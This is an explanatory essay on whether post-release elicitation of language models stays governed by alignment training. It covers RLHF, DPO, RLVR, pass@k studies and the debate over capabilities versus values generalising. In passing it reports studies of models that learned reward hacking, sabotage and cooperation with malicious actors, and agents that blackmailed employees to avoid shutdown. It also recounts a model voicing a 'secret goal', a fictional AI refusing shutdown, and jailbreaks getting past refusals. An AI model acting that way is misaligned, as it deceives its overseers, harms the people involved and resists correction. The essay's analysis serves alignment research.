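# Does elicitation only reveal computation already shaped by alignment training?

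## Pretraining, alignment training and elicitation

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Companies train the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT in stages. The first stage uses an enormous body of text. Later stages teach the network to act as an assistant by answering questions, following instructions and refusing certain requests. After release, users can often get noticeably better work from the same network by rewording a request, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or generating many answers and keeping one. This practice is called elicitation, and it doesn't change the network.

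Whether the extra performance is safe depends partly on where it comes from. If the computation behind it was already in the network when developers trained the network on human values, that training may have shaped the computation too. Or the training may have changed only which results appear in the answer and left the underlying skill as it was. Deciding between these possibilities requires some knowledge of what each stage of training does to a network.

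### How a language model produces text

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network converts the tokens into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of five hundred tokens takes roughly five hundred runs of the network.

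The layers' computation depends on the weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers adjusted during training. A new prompt changes the input and the intermediate values inside the network (its activations), but not the weights. Since the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, fixed weights also define a probability distribution over complete answers to any given prompt. The mathematics of alignment training uses that distribution.

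### What each training stage changes

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that came next in its training text. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped. Both models had the fact, and the later training changed the text they produced around it.

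Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token training on those examples alone. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and basic instruction-following.

In preference training, people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a 2-point lead for A means about an 88% chance. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, this mainly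 affects style and hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller gain in capability. Developers also use preference training to make models refuse harmful requests.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a procedure that replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The procedure rewards the model only when the program confirms its answer, as it can in mathematics. This trains competence, and counts as alignment training only when the check tests the model's conduct.

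The same team published scores for its 405B model after each training stage. Preference training with DPO, a method explained below, raised the model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.4% to 49.8%, while its score on competition mathematics problems fell from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the mathematics score to 67.3 and barely changed the chat result. The average over six safety tests hardly changed (87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO, 86.7 at the end), so in this recipe most of the measured safety was in place before preference training began. The contribution of each stage may well differ in other developers' recipes.

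### The KL-regularised objective

Training on reward alone ruins a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible model under such an objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For prompts x and answers y, training tries to maximise

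average of r(x, y) − β × KL( p_new(y | x) ‖ p_ref(y | x) )

where r is the reward, p_new is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of departing from it. The average runs over the training prompts and over answers that the new model generates.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

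p_new(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. To prove that this solution is optimal, we can write the KL term as the average of log(p_new / p_ref) and substitute it into the objective. This gives β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between p_new and the right-hand side of the solution. β log Z(x) does not depend on the model being trained, and the divergence cannot fall below zero, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are the same.

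If the reference is the base model, the ideal trained distribution is therefore the base distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In practice the reference is usually the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, uses this reference, so its reweighting starts from a distribution that fine-tuning has already changed.

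Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a courteous one 10% of the time, and the courteous answer earns one more point of reward. Under the formula, the courteous answer rises to about 23% with β at 1 and to about 86% with β at 0.25. The procedure reweights outputs that were already possible, so an answer that the reference model could never produce stays at zero whatever its reward, and a possible answer with a very low reward becomes rarer but never disappears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes that the procedure "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses".

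Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the formula for the reward, which gives β log(p_new / p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

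Real networks fall short of the exact solution. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the weights that can reproduce the target distribution. The penalty may also matter less than the algebra would imply. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance.

The most important gap for safety concerns the prompts. The formula holds for each prompt separately, but training optimises the objective only on average over the prompts that developers used. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) observes that human feedback "only covers a tiny fraction of possible interactions". *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends performance guarantees to new prompts, but only if the training prompts cover them well. *Generalisation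 of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the shift in prompts as a separate term from the shift in the model's answers. Far from the training prompts, the network's behaviour depends on how the weight changes generalise, which the objective does not determine.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model on coding tasks where it learned to cheat to get reward. This led the model to also engage in sabotage and cooperate with malicious actors. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts then restored good behaviour on chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute followed up on this work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

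### Circuits and latent capabilities

The formula also specifies only how probable each answer should be, not how the network computes that probability. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, have found circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can score equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They also argue that alignment methods shape this internal structure only indirectly, through the data. This is a position paper, but its point that networks with equal scores can work differently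 is hard to dispute. Harmful answers could become less probable because a circuit has changed or because an old circuit's result no longer reaches the output.

A latent capability is a skill that a model's weights support but that ordinary use does not reveal. The best evidence for such skills comes from very small interventions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred parameters can hardly encode a new skill, so the pretrained model probably already had much of the competence.

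That experiment changes the weights slightly, and "elicitation" can refer either to methods that change weights or to methods that leave them fixed. Lambert uses the word for all of post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, which he compares to a Formula 1 team improving a car all season on one chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 between versions that differed mainly in post-training. He now thinks this view of post-training fits light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used for frontier models, and researchers still dispute whether RLVR adds skills or sharpens existing ones. The safety question concerns elicitation in the narrower sense, where the weights stay fixed.

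### Elicitation and the gains after release

Elicitation with fixed weights takes a few main forms. Prompting changes the input, such as by adding a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate reasoning before it answers, and earlier steps become input to later ones. Sampling draws several answers to the same prompt, and its standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, pass@100 is about 63%. To benefit from this, a user needs a way to pick out the right answer, such as a majority vote or a separate checker.

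Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare how much various such techniques improve performance, using a common scale called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C uses a technique, and a model without it would have needed an estimated training compute of C′ to perform as well on a benchmark, the gain is C′ divided by C. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance on that benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

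| Technique | Comparison behind the estimate | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and solved examples beat the 175-billion version without them on a language-understanding benchmark | more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | PaLM 62B gained more from it than from growing to 540B on school mathematics | about 9 | up to 10 times |
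| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a trained verifier | GPT-3 6B beat a fine-tuned 175B on school mathematics | more than 26 | about 200 times |
| 1,000 times as many samples | AlphaCode 300M with a million samples beat the 9B model with a thousand | more than 100 | about 1,000 times |

Only the prompting and chain-of-thought rows involve elicitation without outside help. The verifier is a fine-tuned model, and AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, discarded candidate programs that failed example tests. The survey also covered web browsers, calculators and extra training data, which add something the original weights did not contain.

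These figures are dated, and they were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They warn that PaLM 540B had too little training for its size, which inflates the chain-of-thought estimate, and they found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation on more recent models. Few-shot prompting was worth only a factor of about 2 on two other benchmarks. A large ratio can also mean only that extra training compute does little for the task. Still, the errors would have to be very large for the real gains to be negligible.

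After a developer tests a model for safety and releases it, anyone with access can try a better prompt at almost no cost. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating measured dangerous capabilities as a lower bound and keeping a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before capabilities reach a level of real concern.

Chain of thought has changed most since that survey. PaLM users prompted it by including worked examples of reasoning, whereas current frontier models are trained to reason at length before they answer. Lambert describes how reinforcement learning on mathematics problems leads a base model to write out full chains of thought, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning has also come to use more compute. DeepSeek R1, which popularized RLVR, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used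 to pretrain its base model. By 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling RLVR could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

Chain of thought now comes partly from training, and the tendency to reason at length is already in the weights when a model is released. Users can still ask for more of it or sample it many times. The basic form of RLVR produces this tendency by rewarding correct final answers, without directly rewarding how the reasoning reaches them.

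## The argument and its premises

The hope that alignment training has already shaped whatever elicitation draws out rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Elicitation leaves the weights unchanged.
2. So the computation that elicitation draws out already existed during alignment training.
3. Alignment training conditioned the computation that existed, so trained values influence how it proceeds.
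4. That conditioning still holds under elicitation.

If all four premises hold, a model that behaved well before release should keep behaving well as users get more out of it.

Premise 1 is true by definition, because a method that changed the weights would not count as elicitation. The premise therefore can't support any conclusion about values, since it is just as true of a base model or a model someone deliberately trained to cause harm.

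Premise 2 differs from premise 1 because "computation" can mean either the weights or what the network does with them on a particular input. The weights existed during alignment training, but a run on a prompt that nobody had yet written existed only as a capacity. Training affects capacities through the runs that take place during it, so a circuit with no effect on the answers in those runs gets no direct correction. The circuit may still change as a side effect, since circuits share weights, but nothing steers that change towards good conduct.

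The order of training can also undermine premise 2. In the Tülu 3 recipe, RLVR came last. Whether RLVR creates new skills or only sharpens existing ones is still in dispute, but if it creates new ones, those skills did not yet exist during the earlier alignment training.

Premise 3 needs its own evidence because training can make an answer rarer without changing the circuit that produces it. Alignment training also isn't the only training that shapes the computation. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, where a model can earn reward for appearing to succeed. It adds that training aimed at the model's character has not fixed the problem in practice. If this is right, reinforcement learning has shaped the same computation as alignment training, sometimes in the opposite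 direction.

Premise 4 is a stronger assumption for some forms of elicitation than for others. Repeated sampling departs least from the training conditions, because each answer comes from the same distribution as before. But a user who draws many answers can find the rare ones. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, 2,000 independent attempts will produce at least one about 86% of the time. A user who keeps the highest-scoring answer also selects for success on the task, which may favour an answer that cheats. Prompting changes the input, possibly to something unlike any training prompt. A chain of thought also spreads the computation over many runs of the network.

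### Three meanings of "already shaped"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the phrase "already shaped by alignment training". The phrase could mean that alignment training updated the weights used in a computation. That is probably true of most of a model's computations, but it implies very little. For example, if a model can write software for breaking into a company's network, an update to the weights it uses to do so can make it more polite without changing its knowledge of software flaws.

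The phrase could also mean that trained values influence the work, which is the meaning premise 3 requires. For example, concern for the victim might change which methods the network considers, or stop it from developing an attack at all.

Safety depends on whether trained values govern the resulting behaviour, so that the user doesn't get working attack software. Influencing the computation isn't enough, because a trained concern about harm might become active and add a warning to an answer that still contains the software. Influence isn't necessary either, since an output gate that never failed would keep the software from the user even if the network worked out the whole attack internally. So evidence that alignment training left a dangerous skill intact doesn't show that elicitation will release it, nor does evidence that values influence the skill show that elicitation is safe.

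*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* focuses on the gap between a model's understanding of a rule and its behavior. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. According to the essay, a model trained on the internet should be able to tell that people would disapprove of its giving out a recipe for sarin, a nerve agent, and apparently can tell even while jailbroken. No human rater marked such a recipe as a good answer, so the training signal was correct. AI companies also have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to solve the problem, yet jailbreaks keep working. The essay concludes that the models learned narrow proxies for the rule, which produce correct refusals on the training prompts but fail elsewhere.

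Jailbreaks are a problem for the argument about elicitation because premise 4 has to cover a person with a clever prompt. A common reply is that jailbreaks show misuse by people and are little evidence of a model's own aims. That reply has some force against the essay's larger thesis about misaligned goals, but it doesn't defend premise 4. The essay's explanation is less secure than its observation, because a model might have learned the rule quite broadly but give it too little weight when a prompt strongly encourages breaking it.

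The most developed case for real influence on the computation is *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it. They also argue that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. Their evidence includes experiments on features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are strongly active on pretraining text in which people show those traits, and the Assistant shows the same traits when researchers inject these features into the network's activations.

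If values belong to a simulated character in this way, we should expect them to affect the character's plans as well as its final answers, and that would count as conditioning. But Marks and colleagues also allow for smaller changes. A network trained never to produce sexual content might run its simulation as before and then pass the result through something like a "content filter". They are unsure how complete their account is and describe several possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to its characters. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. The "router" view falls between these two, with training creating a simple mechanism that picks which character to run. Safety would then depend on that mechanism, however deeply each character's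 values shaped its plans.

The persona account therefore supports premise 3 and makes premise 4 harder to defend. Tools that decompose a pretrained network's activity into features usually work well on the post-trained version too. This suggests that post-training mostly changes which of the model's existing characters appears, so an unusual prompt may bring out a different one. Marks and colleagues opened Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal from stories about AI takeover, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and attribute it to fictional AIs in the pretraining text. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a few words can move a model's reasoning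 away from its trained character without changing any weights.

### Depth and coverage

The depth of trained values is easy to confuse with their coverage. Depth is where the values act. They might affect early layers of the network or only the last few, and they might act throughout a response or only in its opening words. Coverage is the range of inputs and situations in which they act.

A gate can be shallow and still have complete coverage. Suppose the model that can write break-in software has a mechanism in its last layers that recognises attack code in every programming language, at every point in a response and in every kind of task, and always replaces it with a refusal. The network still computes the attack, but nobody ever receives it.

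Suppose instead that concern for the victim shapes the model's work from the earliest layers and the first line of its reasoning, but that the developer instilled this concern only through chat conversations. An automated program then gives the model a list of server addresses and a failing test, with no human present and no mention of a victim. The concern never becomes active, so the model writes the attack. The model with the shallow gate is safer than this one, even though this model's values are deeper.

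Depth still matters, because it affects how coverage is likely to fail. A gate that reacts to the finished answer has to recognise harm in the answer itself, so a user may get past it by splitting a task into pieces that look innocent. Values that act on the plan have more information available. Depth also matters when intermediate steps have effects of their own, as when an agent runs commands before finishing its task. However, elicitation can't delete a gate, because the weights stay fixed. It can only supply inputs on which the gate doesn't act, or draw samples until one gets through. Experiments that remove a gate by editing weights or activations are therefore better evidence about premise 3 than about premise 4.

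On coverage, *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) usefully separates a model's capabilities (roughly, what it would succeed at if it tried) from its propensities (how it tends to behave). Alignment training is meant to change propensities. For the change to last after release, it has to carry over to new situations and new scaffolds, the software around a model that builds its prompts, organises its reasoning and carries out its commands. Standard preference training works mostly on short, single exchanges, whereas an agent built on the same model receives long streams of mixed information, gets feedback from its surroundings, and works through many steps.

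Their example is a model that learns it is about to be replaced. A typical safety questionnaire states the facts outright, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. In the realistic version, the news is in an office email among lunch plans, gossip about rival laboratories and a fire-safety policy, and nobody points out that there is a decision to make. Training on the questionnaire may have little effect on what the model does in the realistic version, even if its answers are sincere.

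Several studies that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite suggest that this gap is real. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, without any jailbreak. In up to 96% of cases in one set of simulated scenarios, agents from all the leading providers took harmful actions such as blackmailing employees to avoid being shut down, although the users' requests were harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, which after RLHF behaved well in chat but not as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and say that the typical size of the gap is unknown. Agents also have tools, so these results don't isolate what comes from the model's weights.

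Even scaffolds that do little more than organise a model's reasoning can greatly change its performance. One raised success at the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. The experiment measured skill, not conduct, but it shows that a model can work very differently from usual without any change to its weights. There is no obvious reason why its trained values would always carry over to the new way of working. Developers can and probably should include agents in alignment training, but they can't include every scaffold, because outsiders build most of them after release.

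*Broadening the training set for alignment* uses an image recogniser trained on forks to illustrate how far an input can be from the training set. A new fork of similar design, seen from familiar angles, is only slightly outside it, and most safety tests are like this. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is much further out. The essay likens training a model as a chatbot and hoping it generalises to "running the world" to this second case. Elicitation ranges from rewording a question, which usually stays close to training, to hours of self-directed reasoning on an unfamiliar problem, which may be far from it.

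A more radical objection is that "aligned model" is a category mistake, because alignment belongs to a whole system. It dates from 2023, when developers were starting to run GPT-4 in automated loops. A system can work toward a bad end even if every call to the model inside it looks acceptable, just as a company can act against its customers' interests while each employee honestly tries to serve them. The objection probably overstates the case, since a model that refuses harmful work in any context does make harmful systems harder to build. Still, safety in single calls doesn't establish premise 4 for elicitation that combines many of them.

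### Whether skills or values generalise further

Premise 4 is also part of an older dispute about what happens to an AI system's values as its abilities grow. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) argues that capabilities generalise better than alignment. He says many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking because those lessons rest on a common logical structure, which he compares to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. In his view, this structure doesn't determine what a system uses its abilities for, and no comparable force pulls the system towards human goals. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training and its alignment turns out to be shallow.

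Soares illustrates this with a fictional company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to let operators remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to give the right answers to moral dilemmas, so the company decides that alignment was easy. When the AI's abilities then generalise to new conditions, it still reasons accurately but is no longer willing to accept shutdown. His main precedent is evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproductive success but produced people who invented contraception.

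*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews this debate and quotes a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. When a system has a wrong belief, reality "hits back" through failed predictions, but nothing similar happens when a system has the wrong goals. This applies fairly directly to elicitation. A model that reasons for longer can catch an arithmetic mistake because its results conflict, but pursuing a bad aim need not produce any such conflict. We might therefore expect longer reasoning to improve skills more reliably than conduct, unless training has taught the model to check its plans against some explicit standard.

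Soares is concerned with systems that master whole sciences and threaten the world, so his argument applies only partly to elicitation with a better prompt or a thousand samples. It also rests on an abstract mechanism and one historical case. He concedes that sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. That makes his view hard to test on current models.

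Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the historical case. Evolution adjusts genes once per generation, while a brain learns throughout a lifetime. Pope calculates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at a conservative two per second. Nearly all of that learning used to be lost at death. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it through culture, human knowledge could advance roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers don't train systems by running a vast learning process and then deleting the results, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

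Pope also expects alignment techniques to keep working after sudden advances in capability. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven capability improvements, and predicts no catastrophic interference between any technique and any improvement. For example, engineers might have to retune RLHF for a model that can look up documents, but they wouldn't have to abandon it. His main exception is methods that depend on a network's internal structure. His prediction may well be right, but it concerns techniques that developers reapply to each new model, whereas premise 4 concerns values that training has already put into one fixed set of weights. Nobody reruns RLHF when a user asks for longer reasoning, so his prediction could be right even if premise 4 is false.

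A comment under Pope's post comes closer to the argument about elicitation. Another reader had asked whether very long chains of thought revive the comparison with evolution, since a great deal of work now happens inside a process that developers supervise only loosely. The commenter replied that the comparison still fails, partly because a model does not start from scratch in each chain of thought and so keeps its representations of human values. This is true because the weights are fixed, but a model can represent human values without acting on them. It also needs such representations to deceive people effectively or to predict what will offend them.

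The strongest optimistic position is that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes it to Beren Millidge (2024) as well as to Pope. On this view, judging an outcome is much easier than bringing it about. Byrnes's example is that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If training gives an AI system human preferences, those preferences can cover actions that neither people nor the system yet know how to perform. A model can also learn what people value from pretraining text, which discusses it extensively.

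One piece of evidence for this view is that the part of a reward model that scores answers is often very small, sometimes a single layer on top of a large network that already does the difficult work of understanding them. If so small a part can score answers well, the information it needs must already be easy to read from the network. But this fits the gating picture equally well, because a small component can score answers from a capable network's internal state without changing how the network reached that state. The reward model also normally isn't used after training. The released model has to apply the judgement itself, and the ease of scoring answers doesn't show that it will.

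Byrnes says the disagreement is about whether a good motivation is robust to changes in the system's situation. A robust motivation to be helpful or obedient can guide an AI system well beyond what its trainers foresaw. The pessimists doubt that the motivation survives once the system produces new ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them indefinitely, because each round gives it options that its training never covered. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that released models could not yet do this to any significant degree, because they lost whatever they had worked out during use when the context window (the text a model can take in at once) ran out. This is some reason to think that elicitation from fixed weights is less disruptive than the pessimists fear. The limit has loosened as context windows have grown and scaffolds have added external memory.

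So neither side establishes premise 4. The optimists make a good case that a model can represent human values accurately in unfamiliar situations. But for elicitation to be safe, those representations must also control how the model behaves in those situations, and only tests of elicited behaviour can show whether they do.

### Observations that would separate conditioning from gating

Models often stay competent after losing their safety behaviour. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that larger Llama 3 models show more dangerous capabilities once researchers remove their safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* finds that jailbreaks reduce performance less in more capable Claude models, though the losses are larger on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

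Output gating explains this easily, but conditioning could too. Trained values might direct a skill without being part of it, just as a chemist who loses her scruples still knows chemistry. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to examine both how the computation proceeds and whether the skill survives.

| Test | Expected under output gating | Expected under conditioning |
|---|---|---|
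| Read the network's activations while it refuses a request | The harmful answer, or a plan for it, is already there | The plan is absent, or differs from the one a base model would form |
| Find where the aligned model departs from its base model | Mostly in late layers and the opening words of a response | In earlier layers too, and throughout the response |
| Suppress the component that produces refusals | The harmful answer appears much as the base model would have given it | The answer still differs in substance, for example by avoiding the most damaging method |
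| Change the internal representation of a value partway through a task | The decision to answer changes, or the wording does | The plan changes |
| Set a task with a harmful shortcut that nobody asks for | The network develops the shortcut internally and drops it from the answer | The network turns to other methods before it has developed the shortcut |

No single row would settle the question. A chain of thought is itself output, so a gate can remove a shortcut from the written reasoning while the network still computes it. Activations may contain information that researchers can read but the network never uses. A comparison with the base model will pick up changes in format and style unrelated to values, unless the experiment controls for them.

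The answer may also differ between values within one model. Refusals of dangerous requests could work mainly as a gate, while a tendency towards honesty could shape reasoning from the start. Even clear evidence of conditioning would apply only to the inputs tested, so to support premise 4, researchers would have to repeat the tests under elicitation, with unusual prompts and long chains of thought. Counting harmful answers in ever larger samples is a poor substitute because, under either account, a small chance of failure on each attempt becomes a large chance of at least one failure over thousands of attempts.

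## Prompting and repeated sampling: was the skill already in the model?

Premise 2 is that whatever elicitation draws out was already in the model during alignment training. A right answer from a better prompt or more samples doesn't prove this, even though the weights haven't changed, because the user may have got it by luck or put most of the answer into the prompt. And even if the model had the skill all along, the skill may have appeared so rarely in its answers that alignment training had almost no examples of it to act on.

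### What pass@k measures

If each sample is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 1% per sample, pass@k rises from about 63% with 100 samples to over 99% with 500. In practice, researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct sample. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

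A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so very different models can have the same score. Suppose one model solves every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but at k = 100 the first model scores almost 100% and the second still scores 10%. Training that makes a model more consistent can therefore raise pass@1 while leaving pass@100 unchanged or even lowering it.

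A nonzero chance of success is weak evidence of a usable skill. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it gives some probability to every correct proof that fits in its output. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even tokens picked at random would produce the right reasoning if k were astronomically large. Guessing can also succeed at realistic values of k. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that can't do any mathematics and picks one at random has a pass@1024 of about 64%.

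Even a real skill that shows up once in a hundred attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can throw away the 99 failures, but a patient asking about a drug interaction can't tell which answer is right.

### Base models against their RLVR-trained versions

Premise 2 fails for any skill that a later stage of training adds, so it matters whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) creates skills or only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

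Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR at large k. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with RLVR-trained versions released by other teams. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The RLVR versions did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results, although most of those comparisons started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

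The team also ran its own training on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
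| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" RLVR models at large k is stronger than these results justify. At step 150, the difference on Omni-MATH is less than one point, and the trained model is ahead on MATH500. The paper also tested six RLVR algorithms, and all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. The table does show that RLVR more than doubled the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt but barely changed the range of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

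The lists of solved problems fit this. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning. For GSM8K problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, they found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems they found one for 5 out of 6, leaving aside an ambiguous case.

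If Yue and colleagues are right, the models learned these mathematical skills in pretraining. That supports premise 2, but it also means the models had the skills before anyone trained them on values. The paper's comparison with distillation, where a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, supports the premise less. A distilled 7B model beat its base model at every k, which suggests that it had learned new ways of reasoning. A developer who distils a model after alignment training could therefore add skills that the alignment training never shaped.

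### The case for new skills

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability because it counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade each chain of thought several times and checked some of the grades themselves.

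Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as before. On CoT-Pass@K the RLVR model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorised them. The gap was hard to see on MATH500 and another contest benchmark, AMC23, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

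They also explain why a reward for right answers should improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts at a problem, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time while flawed reasoning reaches it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning score 0.64 above that on average, and flawed attempts score 0.16 below it. The training algorithm makes above-average attempts more likely, so correct reasoning becomes more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. This works whenever correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer.

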